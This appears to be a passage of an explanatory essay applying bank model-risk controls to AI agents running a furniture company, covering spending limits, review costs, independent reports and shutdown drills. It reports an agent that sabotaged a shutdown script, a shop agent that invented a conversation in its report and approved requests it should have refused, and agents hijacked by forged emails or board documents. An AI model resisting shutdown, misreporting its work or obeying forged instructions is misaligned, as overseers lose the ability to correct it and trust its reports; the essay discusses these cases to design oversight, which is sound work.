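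The instruction may have encouraged this conduct, and Andon Labs saw signs that the model knew it was in a simulation, so it might behave differently in a real business. In April 2026 Andon Labs ran a more realistic trial, giving an agent called Luna a leased shop in San Francisco, where it chose the stock, set the prices and hired staff. Andon Labs was the legal employer and guaranteed the staff's pay whatever Luna decided.

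These businesses are tiny, and customers in the two offices treated tricking the agent as a game. Better models have come out since. None of the experiments compared AI-run businesses with and without independent validation, so they are more useful for showing what can go wrong than for measuring how well the bank method would prevent it.

### Acting without a separate decision

When a bank uses a credit score, a person or another program can intervene before the loan is made, but an AI agent that orders timber can act without such a check unless the company adds one. If a forged email causes the agent to pay a $400,000 deposit, accurate forecasts of timber prices won't prevent the loss.

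The best reply is to limit what the system can do, using payment software that it cannot change. According to Mayer Brown, the OCC suggests that a statement of purpose could separate the actions a system may take on its own from those that require "review, approval, abstention, or escalation". For the furniture company, orders of up to $100,000 might go through automatically, while larger ones might need approval.

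A limit on single orders is easy to get around, even by accident, because the system could split a $500,000 purchase into six smaller ones. The company therefore also needs a daily limit. It normally spends about $1.2 million each working day, so it might set the limit at $2 million. If someone outside the buying department reviews the spending every evening, the system can waste at most $2 million before a person could notice. With a weekly review, it could waste up to $10 million. Directors can decide whether the company could survive such a loss.

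A spending limit will sometimes block good purchases, for example when a supplier offers a large discount before a holiday. Someone then has to raise the limit, and if that person approves every request, it no longer protects the company. Spending limits also don't prevent unfair hiring, which can harm thousands of applicants without any large payment.

### What human approval costs

Bank staff could override a credit score, and their overrides gave validators useful evidence. But when a system places 120 orders a day, people can review only some of them. In this example, about 300 of the company's orders each year exceed $100,000. Reviewing them at two hours each takes 600 hours, which costs $45,000 at $75 an hour. Lowering the threshold to $20,000 would raise the number of reviews to 3,000 and the cost to $450,000, not including the cost of delays.

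Requiring approval is useful only if reviewers catch bad orders. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank show that its oversight worked, but if a reviewer rejected nothing, the records don't show whether the reviewer missed bad orders or there were none to catch. The company could find out by planting 50 bad orders a year among the real ones. A reviewer who catches 45 of them is doing the job, while one who catches only 15 is mostly approving orders without checking them.

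People can't approve every price. If the system revises all 4,000 prices daily and each takes one minute to check, checking them would take about 67 hours of work a day. The company therefore has to rely on human-on-the-loop control, in which someone watches the system. Steptoe adds that effective oversight of autonomous systems may require being able to suspend activity promptly, reduce an agent's permissions and contain the effects of what it has already done.

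A company can also extend a system's authority in stages. Michael Hsu, then head of the OCC, said in 2024 that electronic trading systems first supplied information to traders, then assisted them, and finally traded for them. According to ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024), he warned that the damage from weak controls rises steeply at each stage, and wanted banks to establish controls and settle accountability before moving to the next. The buying system might advise staff for six months, then draft orders for approval, and only then place small orders itself. The company would give up some savings in the first year, but it would learn how often its experienced buyers reject the system's suggestions while they still work there.

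### Who can restrict an AI manager

In a bank, risk-control staff can restrict a model over the objections of the head of lending, and the model takes no part in the dispute. This arrangement is weaker when an AI system does the head of lending's job. At the furniture company, the obvious person to restrict the buying system is the purchasing manager. If another agent has replaced her, the company has the same problem as the shop at Anthropic, where one agent was responsible for refusing another's requests but usually approved them.

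Human managers may also fail to restrict a system they depend on. A sales director whose bonus rises with the pricing system's profits has the same conflict of interest as a lender with a sales target. And she may no longer have the staff to set prices without it.

The system might even interfere with an attempt to shut it down. Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported in 2025 that some OpenAI models, including o3, sabotaged a script meant to shut them down, in some runs even after being told to allow it. The experiments were artificial, and a buying agent may never do anything similar. But keeping the off switch outside the agent's reach takes little effort, so the company has no reason to take the risk.

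A named person outside the business units should therefore have the power to restrict each system, and should report to the board's audit committee. The forged board documents in the newsroom show that the company also has to control who can change a system's authority. If the agent decides whether an instruction from the board is real, anyone with a convincing document can take control of it. The company secretary could instead make such changes in separate software, without needing the agent's approval. A senior employee with the power to restrict systems might cost $200,000 a year. She will sometimes stop something harmless, and the managers who use the systems will complain.

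### Reports that a system writes about itself

Bank directors depend on reports, but many of the facts in them come from people who did not develop the model. A company that has automated its management may also use AI to write its board papers, and the system that manages cash would then report on its own performance. JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank both changed a measure that showed too much risk. A system that controls its own reports could do the same without anyone noticing that a decision had been made.

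Such a report can mislead directors without any intent to deceive. The shop agent at Anthropic wrote that it had discussed restocking with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. A report can also steer the board even if every sentence in it is accurate. If the acquisition system considers 200 companies and presents three, it has already made the most important judgement by ruling out the other 197.

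The remedy is to build the report from records the system doesn't control, such as bank statements, suppliers' invoices, payroll and complaints that customers send to a separate address. If the system falsely reports 3% of its refunds as paid, an employee who compares 100 randomly chosen refunds with the bank statement has about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the false reports. For acquisitions, a few directors could ask to see ten randomly chosen companies from those rejected, along with an outside adviser's opinion of them.

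Independent records are slower and less complete. They show that the company paid a sawmill $80,000, but not why the system chose that sawmill. Someone also has to assemble them, and the company presumably bought the AI partly to avoid such work. Under the oversight pillar of the OCC's examiner framework, as National Law Review describes it, examiners look at whether suitable reports reach the bank's leadership and board, and a report that the system wrote about itself would do little to satisfy them.

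### Testing the shutdown

Every control described so far depends on the company being able to switch a system off and keep operating. US examiners asked banks about kill switches in June 2026, but they were mainly gathering facts and had not required particular practices (Quartz, 2026, citing Reuters).

National Law Review suggests that a bank check whether it can suspend its agents, revoke their access, preserve prompts and activity logs, reverse unauthorised actions, and keep critical operations going by other means. The furniture company would also have to know which orders were outstanding, because if it stopped the buying system halfway through a change of supplier, it might have cancelled the old timber contract without having signed the new one.

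A drill would reveal such problems before an emergency does. Hughes proposes testing AI developers in a way modeled on the annual stress tests of large US banks. Supervisors would keep the scenario secret so that a developer could not rehearse, and its staff would have to show that they could override the system or shut it down. The furniture company's audit committee could run a smaller drill by telling staff, without warning, to manage prices, purchases and cash without AI for a day.

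If the pricing system raises gross profit by 3%, or $6 million a year, each day without it costs about $16,000, so four one-day shutdown drills a year would cost roughly $66,000. Keeping people who can still do the work would cost more. Five experienced buyers, pricing analysts and treasury staff at $100,000 each would bring the total to about $566,000, a little under a tenth of what the pricing system earns. They would also need regular practice, because a buyer who has not negotiated with a sawmill for three years will not be much use when the system fails. If the company lets these staff go to save money, it can still switch the system off, but it may then have nobody who can order timber.
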